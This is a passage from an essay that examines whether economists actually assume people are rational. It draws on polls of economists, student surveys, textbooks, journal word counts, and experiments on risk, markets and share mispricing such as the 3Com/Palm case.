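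Woodford had already found a reason to doubt the standard assumption of rational expectations. Some economists had used it to argue that inflation will fall if a central bank promises to keep interest rates low for a very long time, because low rates and low inflation go together in the model in the long run. In *Are Low Interest Rates Deflationary?*, García-Schmidt and Woodford (2019) instead assumed that people reason only a limited number of steps about how others will react, and found that the promise raised inflation.

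### What central banks use

Johnson and Ahlander (2026) report in *Hall, Woodford win Nobel prize for work on how to stabilise economies* that central banks and finance ministries around the world use the kind of models Hall and Woodford developed. But most large central banks run several models, which don't all make the same assumption about expectations.

| Model | How people form expectations |
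|---|---|
| Federal Reserve: FRB/US | Economists can choose rational expectations or simple forecasts based on past patterns |
| European Central Bank: New Area-Wide Model | Rational expectations |
| European Central Bank: ECB-BASE | Simple forecasts based on past patterns |
| Bank of England: COMPASS | Rational expectations, but some households just spend their current income |

The Federal Reserve's FRB/US model lets economists choose how people form expectations. They can assume that everyone understands the whole model, or that people forecast from the way a few variables, such as inflation and interest rates, have usually moved together. They can also mix the two, for instance by giving rational expectations only to investors in financial markets and not to households and firms. People who forecast from past patterns can react sensibly to ordinary events but have no way to understand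 a policy that nobody has tried before. Fed economists who want to know how much the effect of a new policy promise depends on people understanding it can run the model both ways and compare the results, using the rational case as the benchmark.

Some critics think such adjustments are not enough. Jacobin's *A Nobel Prize for Being Wrong* (2026) argues that Hall's and Woodford's models encouraged an illusion of stability that kept policymakers from seeing the danger before the crash of 2008. Many models of that time did leave out the banks and mortgages that brought the economy down, and that was a serious failure. But it was largely separate from the assumption of rationality, since a model with forgetful, impatient households and no banks would have missed the crisis too.

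The popular claim is closer to the truth in macroeconomics than in most of economics. For about three decades, leading macroeconomists who built models for policy usually gave households rational expectations, and often represented all the households in a nation as one perfect planner. Haldar's charge of unlimited powers of thought fits that planner well. Her other charges fit badly, because events constantly surprise the planner, and Hall's equations don't specify whether the planner spends money on herself or on her grandchildren. The claim is out of date if it means that macroeconomists know of no alternative. Since at least 1982 they have measured how many households don't plan, and one of the two economists honoured in 2026 for models of rational planners has spent part of his later career working out what happens when people can't see that far ahead.

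## What economists say, teach and publish

In 2017, soon after Richard Thaler won his Nobel prize, the business school where he teaches asked a panel of leading economists whether psychology helps to predict what happens in markets. Robert Hall, who had worked out how a perfect planner would spend, agreed. He thought mistakes were common in isolated decisions, such as taking out a mortgage, but that people do better with decisions they make often. Thaler had made much the same point a year earlier, contrasting buying milk with saving for retirement.

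### The 2017 polls

The Kent Clark Center, the school's polling organisation, asks a fixed panel of well-known economists whether they agree with various statements. This one said that psychological findings about individuals, for example that they reason imperfectly, lack self-control or care about fairness, help to predict "several important types of observed market outcomes" that models with fully rational agents miss. Of the 42 members of the American panel, 25 strongly agreed, 14 agreed and three did not answer. Nobody disagreed or chose "uncertain". Panellists also rated their confidence out of ten, and the average was 8.2 among those who strongly agreed and 5.3 among those who agreed.

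David Autor of MIT asked whether there was still a debate, since this was the third Nobel prize for behavioural economics. Kenneth Judd of Stanford wrote that economists at the US Treasury, including Milton Friedman, used arguments of this kind in 1942 to justify withholding income tax from people's pay. Workers with perfect self-control would not need withholding, because they would set aside the money for the tax bill themselves.

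Some panellists who agreed with the statement defended rational models, though none denied that people make systematic mistakes. Larry Samuelson of Yale credited these models with "an unparalleled mix of parsimony and predictive power", meaning they predict a lot from few assumptions. Anil Kashyap, a colleague of Thaler's, thought it much harder to decide which psychological effects matter consistently across settings, because behavioural models have so many adjustable numbers. Christopher Udry strongly agreed with the statement but found it hard to generalise because results depend so much on context. Daron Acemoglu added that almost all the research had been about individuals and that its implications for markets weren't always clear.

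The European panel was less certain. Chicago Booth reported that no panel member disagreed, but some were uncertain or had no opinion, and 16 of the 49 did not answer. Ľuboš Pástor was uncertain because he thought rational models could also explain most of the puzzling facts, and because the answer depended on what "rationality" means. Martin Hellwig asked whether "fully rational" referred to people's choices or to their expectations, which are different parts of the theory. Jan Pieter Krahnen accepted that nudges had changed how many people join pension funds, but wasn't sure that irrationality was the reason. Pol Antràs agreed with the statement, but called models with fully rational agents "a perfectly good approximation" for many market outcomes.

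These votes are strong evidence against the claim that leading economists believe people are perfectly rational. They are weaker evidence about other economists, since all 42 American panellists came from just nine universities. The panel didn't exist in the 1980s, so the poll can't show whether its members had changed their minds. The recent prize may also have made them more generous. And because the statement was about prediction, an economist could agree with it without ever having used a behavioural model.

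### What graduate students thought important

In the 1980s David Colander and Arjo Klamer surveyed graduate students at six leading American departments and received 212 replies. Grubel (1991), in *The Making of Canadian Economists*, put many of the same questions to Canadian students and compared the results. Students in both surveys rated their agreement that neoclassical economics, the tradition built on agents who optimise and markets that reach equilibrium, was relevant to current economic problems. On a scale where 4 means strong agreement, 3 agreement with reservations and 2 disagreement, the American average was 3.23, but departments differed widely, with Chicago's students averaging 3.66 and Harvard's 2.98. The Canadians averaged 2.97.

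The students also rated how useful reading in other subjects would be for their development as economists. On a scale from 1 (unimportant) to 4 (very important), mathematics scored 3.08 and psychology 2.11, in both countries. Of the eight subjects on the American list, only physics scored lower than psychology. Thaler had published his first paper on consumer choice several years earlier and was about to start his column on anomalies, but the students evidently didn't think they had much to learn from psychologists.

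They didn't accept the usual excuse for ignoring psychology either. Grubel asked the Canadians whether the realism of assumptions is irrelevant to the value of a model, a blunt version of Friedman's argument. The average answer was 2.4, where 2 meant disagreement and was the lowest score anyone with a view could give. This implies that about 60 to 80 per cent of them disagreed. Students received the survey through their professors, and 24 per cent of them replied, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

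Colander repeated the American survey in 2003 and later ran similar ones abroad. Colander and Ñopo compare the answers from the three regions in *Educating Latin American Economists*. The table gives the percentage of students who called each assumption "very important".

| Assumption | United States | Europe | Latin America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational behaviour | 51 | 40 | 41 |
| Rational expectations | 25 | 25 | 33 |
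| Behaviour according to conventions | 9 | 14 | 22 |
| Imperfect competition | 37 | 49 | 66 |

Only 5 per cent of the American students thought the assumption of rational behaviour unimportant, and 43 per cent called it important in some cases. But they distinguished between kinds of rationality, since only half as many called rational expectations very important as said the same of rational behaviour. At the same time, 64 per cent thought it important, at least in some cases, to assume that people follow conventions. These answers don't suggest that the students believed in one correct picture of human beings.

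Colander and Ñopo conclude that Latin American students were learning an economics somewhat closer to the real world, but their evidence is thin. They received 125 replies from 20 schools to an online questionnaire in English, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The Latin Americans were also more likely to be in their first or second year, and called almost everything more important than US students did. Each group's ranking of the assumptions is more informative. Rational behaviour came first in the United States, while imperfect competition came first in both Europe and Latin America.

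None of these students explained what they meant by "important". Some may have thought that people usually behave rationally, and others that rationality is a useful benchmark. Others may only have known that they would have to solve maximisation problems in the exam.

### What the textbooks teach

Students learn the assumption that people are rational well before they learn the exceptions to it. Gregory Mankiw's introductory textbook, for example, covers why people are not always rational in a late chapter on the frontiers of microeconomics, along with unequal information and the economics of voting. Thaler and Imas consider this arrangement typical.

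In *What Students Learn in Economics 101*, Samuel Bowles and Wendy Carlin (2020) studied how introductory textbooks have changed since Paul Samuelson published his in 1948. They used topic modelling, a statistical method that finds themes by looking for words that tend to occur together. They argue that doctoral programmes already teach strategic interaction, limited information and newer models of behaviour, and that first-year students could learn them too. Both helped write a free textbook that teaches these topics, so they aren't neutral judges of its rivals. But the gap they describe between first-year and doctoral teaching explains much of the quarrel between the press and the profession. A journalist who took one economics course and a professor who teaches doctoral students can describe the subject very differently, and both may be right about the part they know.

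Graduate students also start with the rational agent. In *Microeconomic Theory* (1995), long a standard textbook for doctoral courses, Andreu Mas-Colell, Michael Whinston and Jerry Green define rational preferences in the first chapter as complete and transitive. A few pages later they describe an example from Kahneman and Tversky. A shopper is about to buy a stereo for $125 and a calculator for $15 when she hears that one of them is $5 cheaper at another branch, twenty minutes away. Many more people say they would make the trip to save $5 on the calculator than to save $5 on the stereo. Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green use this example to show that preferences can depend on how a choice is described, but they then build most of the theory on rational preferences.

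Doctoral students usually spend their first year on microeconomics, macroeconomics and statistical methods, and choose their own courses later. A student can therefore finish the compulsory courses having met behavioural economics mainly as a list of difficulties. In Colander's surveys, more students strongly agreed that learning economics means learning a set of tools than remembered strongly agreeing before graduate school. The remembered and current shares were 26 and 36 per cent in the United States, 23 and 41 per cent in Europe, and 29 and 54 per cent in Latin America.

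### How economists can agree and carry on as before

Every panellist who answered the American poll agreed that psychology predicts things that rational models miss. Economists can believe this and still teach and use those models, because the poll's statement covered only "several" kinds of outcome. An economist who thinks people choose pensions, mortgages and credit cards badly can strongly agree with it and still study a petrol tax with a model in which drivers optimise. She would be inconsistent only if she had reason to think that drivers' mistakes changed the answer.

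She may also be using the model as a benchmark or an approximation, which she can do without believing that it describes people. Christian Leuz, on the European panel, pointed out that economists don't always use models to predict. A model with rational agents can show, for example, that a shortage could occur even if nobody made a mistake.

Convenience is also a good reason to begin with the rational model, though not a reason to stop there. An economist who can include or leave out each of ten biases has 1,024 possible models to choose from, and only one of them has no biases. Two economists working separately will both think of that one, and each can check the other's work against it.

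Career incentives may also encourage economists to use rational models, which tend to have neat solutions and so suit people whose colleagues admire problem-solving. In the 2003 survey, 51 per cent of American students said that being good at solving problems was very important for getting ahead, while 9 per cent said the same of a thorough knowledge of the economy.

For these reasons, an economist can reasonably praise psychology in a poll and leave it out of her models, but she might also be ignoring it in the markets where she admits it matters. To find out, researchers would have to ask each economist what the agents in her last paper knew, how well they reasoned, and whether she had checked that her conclusions still held when they reasoned less well.

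### Counting words in journals

Economists' publications are better evidence of what they do than their answers to a poll. Geiger (2015), in *The Rise of Behavioural Economics*, searched the full text of more than 100,000 articles in economics journals from 1950 to 2010. The phrase "behavioural economics" was rare until the mid-1990s, but by 2010 it appeared in almost 2 per cent of articles. In five of the most influential journals, about 4 per cent of articles contained it during the 2000s.

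"Bounded rationality" spread earlier, from the mid-1970s, and reached a peak in the top journals in the 1990s. Herbert Simon's other term, "satisficing", was no more common at the end of the period than thirty years before. Geiger concludes that economists adopted Simon's phrase but not really his idea.

All three terms were more common in the top journals than in economics journals generally. This is evidence against the view that an elite kept such ideas out while open-minded economists worked at the margins. Simon said that he had been an outsider to the profession but an insider to its elite. The exception among the top journals was the University of Chicago's *Journal of Political Economy*. Only 17 of its nearly 4,000 articles, about 0.4 per cent, mentioned bounded rationality, compared with just under 1.2 per cent for the five journals together.

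Citations show a similar difference between Simon and his successors. Delcey, Goutsmedt and Truc (2025), in *One Sentence at a Time*, traced how economists have written about rationality, using citation records and a larger collection of 290,000 articles from 1900 to 2009. They report that no more than about one economics article in 500 cited Simon's 1955 paper in any year. By the late 2010s, more than one in 100 cited Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory, and that share was still rising.

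To find discussions of rationality that don't use the word "rational", Delcey and colleagues had a language model turn 61 million sentences into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for sentences with similar meanings. They then picked out the sentences closest in meaning to those in which economists of the same period wrote about rationality. Many of those from the first two decades of the twentieth century came from discussions of railways, taxes, tariffs or farming, and relatively few concerned the theory of utility. The economists who discussed that theory mostly criticised it, especially the American institutionalists, who explained behaviour by laws and customs and thought that the theory rested on bad psychology. In 1922 Rexford Tugwell urged his fellow economists to move beyond the "rigid classical homo economicus". Economists were therefore challenging this figure at least half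 a century before the psychologists who, in the popular story, were the first to do so. But the critics lost, and by the 1950s economists were writing about rationality mainly as consistent choice.

"Rational" was most common in economics journals in the 1980s, when "rational expectations" appeared about fifteen times as often as the other leading phrases containing "rational" or "rationality". Mentions of rationality in those years therefore mostly referred to one assumption about people's forecasts, and much of the writing on it was about macroeconomics.

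Counts like these can't show how many economists assume rational agents. An article that mentions behavioural economics may do so only to dismiss it. An article on consumer demand may never use the word "rational", because its author has simply written

maximise u(x, y) subject to px + y ≤ I,

which assumes a consumer who picks the best bundle she can afford. Computers also read equations badly in scanned articles, so Delcey and colleagues warn that models are less visible in their results, though models are an essential part of the story.

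The subject codes that economists attach to their articles don't solve the problem. Articles have carried a code for behavioural economics only since 2007, and John Conlisk's well-known 1996 survey, "Why Bounded Rationality?", is catalogued under economic methodology and general microeconomics. To learn what models assume, researchers would have to draw a random sample of articles and work through the mathematics in each. Geiger's "one in 25" is the share of articles in top journals that mention the field, and the share that contain a behavioural model could be higher or lower.

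### Two meanings of "mainstream"

Behavioural economics is well established by the usual signs of success. Jensen, in *Maps of Behavioral Economics*, lists posts at the most prestigious universities, research centres, journals, textbooks and growing use by policymakers. Historians and philosophers of economics still argue about whether the field is mainstream, partly because they use the word in two senses. *Is there a “new” “mainstream” behavioral economics?*, a survey of the dispute, distinguishes whether the field is successful among elite economists from whether its content belongs to the standard approach, since either could be true without the other.

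Esther-Mirjam Sent argued in 2004 that behavioural economics had succeeded because its content was close to the standard approach. She contrasted an "old" behavioural economics, in which Simon and others wanted to replace the standard theory, with a "new" one that grew out of Kahneman and Tversky's work and started from the standard theory. In her account, mathematical difficulties had weakened the standard theory, and the new behavioural economists helped to rebuild it. This fits Laibson's and Rabin's models, which keep the standard model as a special case.

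John Tomer disagreed in 2007. He compared several kinds of behavioural economics with the mainstream on six qualities, such as rigidity and narrowness, and concluded that the newer kind was a distinct school. He explained its use of mathematics as a compromise, and quoted Rabin's description of formal models as a "necessary evil". Peter Earl and Ti-Ching Peng agreed with Sent in 2012, using 24 questions on which a school of economics can be orthodox or not. They classed the new behavioural economics as orthodox on 17, unorthodox on four and mixed on three.

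The total gives every question the same weight, which makes it less informative than it looks. Two of the four unorthodox answers were that people don't obey the axioms of rational choice and that firms and governments can manipulate people's choices. Those two matter more than most of the other 22 for judging whether economists assume rationality. A behavioural economist may use equilibrium and calculus like everybody else, but if the consumers in their models fall for a misleading price, they have dropped the assumption that the critics complain about.

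Another weakness of Sent's evidence is that she relied heavily on what behavioural economists had said about their own field. The survey's authors think they may be the least reliable sources on it. Behavioural economists have reason to present their work as a modest extension to get papers accepted, and as a revolution to sell books. Thaler has done both, though he and Imas now deny that there has been a paradigm shift.

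In *We're All Behavioral Economists Now* (2019), Erik Angner answered the argument that behavioural economics will disappear once standard theory has absorbed it. He replied that the resulting theory would be behavioural and no longer neoclassical. On that view, a macroeconomist who adds inattentive households to Woodford's model is doing behavioural economics, whatever she calls herself. Sent could describe the same macroeconomist as rescuing the standard approach. They would disagree only about what to call the model, which doesn't affect whether its households are rational.

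### What governments do

David Halpern, who led the British government's "nudge unit", the Behavioural Insights Team, thinks behavioural economics has succeeded in universities without changing policy. In *Fixing the holes in economics*, Halpern (2025) argues that economic practice in finance ministries around the world has "changed remarkably little", despite a series of Nobel prizes for work that challenged the classical model. He reports that Gus O'Donnell, the head of Britain's civil service during the financial crisis, wanted a major overhaul of economic models and supported the creation of the nudge unit. O'Donnell later reflected that the Treasury seemed to have gone back to business as usual.

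The main exception is pensions. In the standard model, it should hardly matter whether workers have to sign up for a pension or opt out of one, because filling in a form takes very little effort compared with what years of employer contributions are worth. Britain and New Zealand, among others, nevertheless switched to enrolling workers automatically, and about 91 per cent of eligible workers stayed in. By contrast, Raj Chetty and colleagues found that each dollar the Danish government spent on tax subsidies for pensions raised saving by about one cent. About 85 per cent of savers didn't react to the subsidy, and the rest moved money they would have saved anyway.

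Halpern finds it curious that governments have introduced automatic enrolment but kept the subsidies, which cost tens of billions a year. They have also mostly ignored another part of the original proposal, automatic increases in workers' contributions whenever their pay goes up. This is his best example, because the officials had already accepted the behavioural evidence on one half of a policy and could have applied it to the other half.

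His general claim is harder to assess. Most of his examples are British, he doesn't measure how often ministries use behavioural research, and he spent years selling such research to governments. He also counts the failure to foresee the 2008 crisis as evidence against the classical model, though that failure had more to do with leaving out banks than with assuming rational households. Central banks, which also make economic policy, have used models with simple forecasting rules alongside rational expectations.

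Governments may leave a policy unchanged for reasons other than officials' beliefs about rationality. A finance minister might keep the tax subsidy for pensions even if she knew that it raised saving by only one cent for each dollar it cost, because abolishing it would anger the millions of savers who receive it. Halpern himself considers the possibility that economic policymakers don't draw much on economic theory. If so, their pension subsidies reveal little about what economists assume.

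## Where the rational model fails and where it holds

Only tests of behaviour can show how well the rational model approximates what people do, whatever economists believe or publish. But the answer can depend on which tests are chosen. Someone who collects only anomalies will conclude that the model always fails, while someone who studies only busy markets may conclude that it always works.

### Two popular choices that lose money

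In his 2016 address, Thaler described a problem in which people make two decisions together. One is between A, a certain gain of $240, and B, a 25 per cent chance of winning $1,000. The other is between C, a certain loss of $750, and D, a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Of those asked, 84 per cent chose A and 87 per cent chose D. These figures add up to 171, so at least 71 per cent chose both A and D.

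| Combination | With a 25 per cent chance | With a 75 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | 240 + 0 = $240 gain | 240 − 1,000 = $760 loss |
| B and C | 1,000 − 750 = $250 gain | 0 − 750 = $750 loss |

B and C together are $10 better in both columns, so anyone who prefers more money to less should choose them, whatever her attitude to risk. When experimenters added up the options and offered the two combinations to another group, everyone in that group chose the better one.

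Prospect theory explains the popular choices well, since it predicts caution about gains and gambling over losses. But people lose money only because they consider each decision separately. They have the preference that the standard model prescribes, and they act on it once somebody else has combined the options for them. The money in this problem was imaginary, which used to be a common objection to such results, but Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker later found people making dominated pairs of choices for real money too.

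For the 2025 edition of *The Winner's Curse*, Thaler and Imas repeated the main experiments on Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants, and published the instructions so that readers could do the same. For chapters that relied on market data, they redid the analysis where possible, using only the years since the original study. They report that all the critical conclusions about anomalies have held up. Imas also had his students rerun classic experiments in class for nearly a decade, and says that none failed.

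Findings in some areas of psychology have replicated much less well. Kahneman had to disavow the attention he gave priming, the unconscious influence of things people have just seen, in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. The replications of Thaler's anomalies are good evidence that they are real, but they can't show that anomalies are typical, because he originally chose these results for contradicting the theory.

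### Consistency outside the university

Andreoni and Miller's economics students made very consistent choices. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv, Müller and colleagues, 2014) tested whether the general population does too, using more than 1,100 Dutch adults from a representative panel. Each participant divided a budget between two accounts 25 times. Only one account would pay out, and each was equally likely to be the one. The cost of putting money into each account changed from one decision to the next.

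The researchers measured how far they would have to shrink people's budgets to make the contradictions disappear. The imaginary subject described earlier had 75 tokens and twice turned down a division that would have cost her 52.5. With slightly less than 70 per cent of her tokens, she could not have afforded the divisions she rejected, and her choices would no longer conflict. Her score is therefore 0.70, while a perfectly consistent person scores 1. The Dutch adults averaged 0.88, so most were neither perfectly consistent nor close to random.

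Richer, better-educated and younger people tended to score higher. A score one standard deviation higher was also associated with about 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, even among people with similar incomes and education. This partly answers Berg and Gigerenzer's complaint that almost nobody had shown that inconsistent people do worse in life. It doesn't prove that inconsistency makes people poor, since a careful person may do better both in experiments and with her savings.

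A high score doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Someone who always puts everything into the first account never contradicts himself. But when the second account is cheaper, he could have had the same chance of a larger payment by putting everything into that one instead.

### The same mistakes without any risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, asked whether people's strange choices among gambles have much to do with risk. He described a set of 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and ten containing nothing, and asked people what the set was worth to them. In one version, he would open a box at random and pay what was inside. In the other, which he called a "mirror" of the gamble, he would pay the average of all 100 boxes. In this example the average is $22.50, paid for certain, so valuing the mirror at any other amount is a mistake, whatever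 someone's attitude to risk.

People made similar mistakes in both versions. They undervalued the set with 90 winning boxes and overvalued one with ten, and did the reverse when the boxes contained losses. This pattern, which economists usually attribute to the way people weigh probabilities, was 97 per cent as strong in the mirrors as in the gambles. Apparent loss aversion was about 80 per cent as strong. Among university students playing for five times as much money, the figures fell to 82 and 54 per cent.

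If Oprea is right, much of prospect theory describes how people handle difficult calculations rather than how they feel about risk. This would not support the rational model as a description of behaviour, because people in his experiment failed to recognise the value of a guaranteed payment. But it would help economists who use the model as a standard for advice, because they could treat the overvaluing of long shots as a mistake to correct rather than a preference.

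The research blog Data Colada argued that the experiment had confused participants. Three quarters of them got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the median participant valued the mirrors correctly and the gambles as prospect theory predicts. In the whole sample, 21 per cent gave at least one incoherent answer, such as valuing a 10 per cent chance of $25 above a 90 per cent chance of the same amount. The figure in earlier experiments was about 3 per cent.

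Confused answers can look just like the ones prospect theory predicts. Someone who picks a value between $0 and $25 at random will say $12.50 on average, which is far too much for a set worth $2.50 and far too little for one worth $22.50. He therefore seems to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, although he hasn't thought about either.

In his *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea pointed out that his questions were meant to train people, who made fewer errors as they went along. He also showed that the pattern holds among people who made no errors on these questions if it is measured by the mean instead of the median. About three quarters of their misjudgements still went in the direction that prospect theory predicts, and those who misjudged the mirrors most also tended to misjudge the gambles most.

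The correlation is Oprea's best evidence, but careless people would tend to be careless about both mirrors and gambles, which could also produce it. The mean is a weak defence, because a few people who answer at random can shift it a long way. Simple choices between two options would avoid much of the confusion, but follow-up studies that used them got conflicting results. George Wu found that people treat gambles and mirrors very differently, while Ferdinand Vieider found almost no difference. Oprea's experiment therefore shows that some apparent attitudes to risk are mistakes, but not how many.

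Economists have no agreed way to tell whether a choice is a mistake. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three methods of identifying risky choices that people could improve. One is to look for specific misconceptions, another is to ask people how confident they are, and the third is to check, as Oprea did, whether the same pattern occurs where it is clearly a mistake. The three methods gave different answers about which choices were mistaken.

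### Results that fit neither theory

What prize would make a 10 per cent chance of winning as attractive as a 9 per cent chance of winning $30? Someone who cares only about average winnings will say $27, because 10 per cent of $27 equals 9 per cent of $30. For *What Do We Really Know About Risk Preferences for Binary Lotteries?*, Farres, O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2026) collected 24,000 answers to questions like this from 800 people.

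Let r be the chance of winning the prize she names, m, and let pr be the chance of winning $30. In this example, r is 0.1 and p is 0.9. Under expected utility, with the utility of nothing set at zero, her answer must satisfy

r × u(m) = pr × u(30).

The r cancels, so she should give the same answer when she compares a 10 per cent chance with a 9 per cent chance as when she compares certainty with a 90 per cent chance. If she is risk-averse, that answer is always below $30 × p. In prospect theory, r doesn't cancel, because the theory distorts each probability separately.

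| Chances compared | Average winnings only | Prospect theory, 1992 values | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 90 per cent | $27 | $20.4 | $20.8 |
| 10 and 9 per cent | $27 | $28.3 | $19.5 |
| 100 and 10 per cent | $3 | $4.4 | $6.3 |
| 10 and 1 per cent | $3 | $7.5 | $6.7 |

Prospect theory predicts choices very well when one prize is certain and the alternative is likely, as in the first row, but fails badly in the second. It predicts that people will favour the long shot when both chances are small, but they were as cautious as in the first row. The last two rows contradict expected utility with risk aversion, under which nobody should answer more than $3. Across the experiment, people were cautious on average whenever p was 0.5 or more and favoured the gamble whenever p was 0.2 or less, almost regardless of r.

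The researchers had seen the same pattern in a pilot. In their plan for the study, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Subproportionality and Risk-Tolerance/Risk-Aversion Properties* (2025), they noted that a newer theory called *upside potential* could explain it. In that theory, a chance q of winning x is worth

qx + q²κ(x),

where κ(x) is an extra value that rises with the prize. If κ is zero, the person cares only about average winnings. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, propose this theory after finding other patterns that no leading alternative to expected utility can explain.

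Random answers may be part of the explanation here too, since they would average $15 whatever the chances. When people answered the same question twice, the correlation between their answers was only 0.57. But random answers alone can't explain why the average was about $12 when p was a half, and the main results didn't change when the researchers left out the 95 least careful participants.

Economists also disagree about whether to ask people for values at all. Most of the evidence against expected utility comes from choices. In an example by the French economist Maurice Allais, someone prefers a certain $1 million to a 98 per cent chance of $5 million, but also prefers a 0.98 per cent chance of $5 million to a 1 per cent chance of $1 million. These preferences are inconsistent with expected utility, because the second pair of gambles is the first with both chances divided by 100. An earlier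 study by many of the same researchers argued that careless choices can create this pattern, and found no systematic sign of it when people stated values instead. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that the tests using values are the biased ones.

These experiments undermine expected utility as an exact description of risky choices, but they don't establish prospect theory as its replacement.

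### Markets that work without clever traders

Vernon Smith, who shared the 2002 Nobel prize with Kahneman, ran experiments in which the standard model did far better. He gave some students cards stating what a unit of an imaginary good was worth to them, and others cards stating what it would cost them to supply one. Nobody knew what was on the other cards. The students then called out bids and offers, which anyone could accept. Within a few rounds, prices usually settled close to the level at which supply equals demand, even with only a couple of dozen traders.

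Suppose four buyers value a unit at $10, $8, $6 and $4, and four sellers have costs of $3, $5, $7 and $9. At any price between $6 and $7, two buyers and two sellers want to trade. Their total gain is the buyers' values minus the sellers' costs, or (10 + 8) − (3 + 5) = $10, which is the largest possible in this market.

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the students with computer programs that made bids and offers at random. The only rule was that the programs could not buy a unit for more than it was worth to them or sell one for less than it cost. These markets achieved close to 100 per cent of the possible gains, about as much as human traders did.

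The small market above shows how this can happen. Suppose the $6 buyer trades with the $3 seller, the $10 buyer with the $5 seller, and the $8 buyer with the $7 seller. There is one trade too many, but the total gain is still (10 + 8 + 6) − (3 + 5 + 7) = $9. The people who trade when they shouldn't have little to gain or lose from it, so their mistakes reduce the total gain only slightly. As with Becker's random shoppers, the constraints produce much of what economists tend to credit to rationality.

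This result weakens both the popular argument that markets can't work well because people are irrational and any claim that a successful market proves its traders are rational. Random traders are also worse at reaching equilibrium prices than at achieving the gains from trade. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that random traders' average price can end up well away from equilibrium when supply and demand curves have different shapes. To predict prices, economists need models in which traders can learn something.

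Smith's traders also had an easy task, since each knew exactly what a unit was worth to her. Thaler and Imas describe 48 auctions in which Max Bazerman and William Samuelson sold jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8, to MBA students. On average, the students guessed that a jar was worth $5.13. Yet the average winning bid was $10.01, because the winner was usually someone who had overestimated the value. Engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield discovered this "winner's curse" when the drilling rights the company won kept yielding less oil than its experts had predicted.

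Smith himself found another limit. In 1988 he, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams let people trade an asset that lasted 15 rounds and paid an average dividend of 24 cents a round, so it was worth $3.60 at the start and 24 cents less after each round. All the traders knew this, but prices often rose far above the asset's value before crashing. Groups that had traded in the experiment before produced smaller bubbles, and after enough practice prices stayed close to value. Reshmaan Hussam, David Porter and Smith later revived the bubbles among experienced traders by changing the dividends and the amount of cash available, which suggests that learning about one market didn't make the traders rational in the next.

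### Levine's defence of selfish rationality

David Levine thinks critics give far too much weight to the failures. In *Is Behavioral Economics Doomed?* (2012), he argues that the standard theory of selfish, rational players explains most behaviour in the laboratory, provided one allows for imperfect learning.

His best example is an experiment on voting that he ran with Thomas Palfrey. They divided people into two groups of different sizes. Each person could pay a private cost to vote, and the group with more votes won a prize. Suppose each member of the winning group gets 100 points more than each member of the losing group, and in a tie everyone gets an amount halfway between. A vote only matters if it makes or breaks a tie, which is worth 50 points to the voter. If the chance of that is 40 per cent, she should vote only when it costs her less than 20 points. But the chance depends on how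 many others vote, and they are each making the same decision.

Hardly anyone could work out the rational model's predictions about turnout in their head, but turnout changed as the model predicted. It fell in larger electorates, rose when the groups were closer in size, and was higher in the smaller group. Turnout was also close to the predicted levels, although fewer people voted than predicted in the smallest electorates and more did in the largest. A quantal response equilibrium, in which people make mistakes but avoid serious ones, fitted better. This is an impressive success for a model that popular writers often dismiss, because few people would have guessed all three results without it.

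Levine's argument is less convincing for the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide $10, and the other can accept or reject the offer. If he rejects it, both get nothing. A selfish responder should accept even a cent, but many refuse $2, and proposers commonly offer $4 or $5. Levine can explain the proposers' offers. If responders accept $2 only half the time, offering $2 earns a proposer $4 on average, less than the $5 he keeps from an equal split. A proposer may also never learn which smaller offers would be accepted, because he sees responses only to the offers he makes.

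The responders are harder to explain. Someone who turns down $2 knows exactly what she is giving up, so she has nothing to learn. She may be perfectly rational, but she isn't selfish. Levine evidently saw the problem, since in 1998 he published a model in which players can be altruistic or spiteful. He can also reply that refusing $2 is a small loss, but a theory that allows any mistake that loses people little may not predict what they do. His best evidence also comes from people who played the same game many times in an afternoon, and people choosing a mortgage don't get that kind of practice.

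### A business worth less than nothing

The rational model should fit share markets better than almost anything else, because professionals trade in them daily for huge sums. The *efficient market hypothesis* combines two claims. One is that investors can't reliably beat the market without taking extra risk. The other is that share prices are correct, meaning that each share's price equals its value based on the company's future profits.

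There is good evidence that the market is hard to beat. Most mutual funds do worse than a fund that holds every share in proportion to the company's market value. Shares that are cheap relative to profits have historically earned more than expensive ones, but economists still argue over whether this is due to mistaken prices or a hidden risk. Even if prices are unpredictable, it doesn't follow that they are correct. Thaler compares them to a toddler running around a playground, whose path is impossible to predict but hardly the result of careful planning. The economist Robert Shiller called the inference from unpredictable prices to correct ones "one of the most remarkable errors in the history of economic thought".

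Economists can rarely test the second claim, because nobody knows what a company is really worth. But sometimes the same asset trades under two names. Thaler and Imas (2025), in *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?*, describe how 3Com sold a few shares in its subsidiary Palm, which made handheld computers. 3Com planned to give the rest to its own shareholders about six months later, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share therefore had to be worth at least 1.525 times as much as a Palm share.

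On the first day of trading, Palm closed at $95 and 3Com at $82. The market was therefore valuing the rest of 3Com at

82 − 1.525 × 95 = −$63 a share,

or about minus $22 billion in total. Yet this business was profitable, and 3Com held about $10 a share in cash. Anyone who wanted Palm shares could have got them more cheaply by buying 3Com, with the rest of the company thrown in for free.

In theory, a trader could have made easy money. For each 3Com share she bought at $82, she could borrow 1.525 Palm shares and sell them for $145, leaving her with $63. When 3Com distributed its Palm shares, she would repay the loan with the ones she received, and keep both the $63 and her share in the rest of 3Com. If enough traders did this, they would push Palm's price down and 3Com's up until the gap closed.

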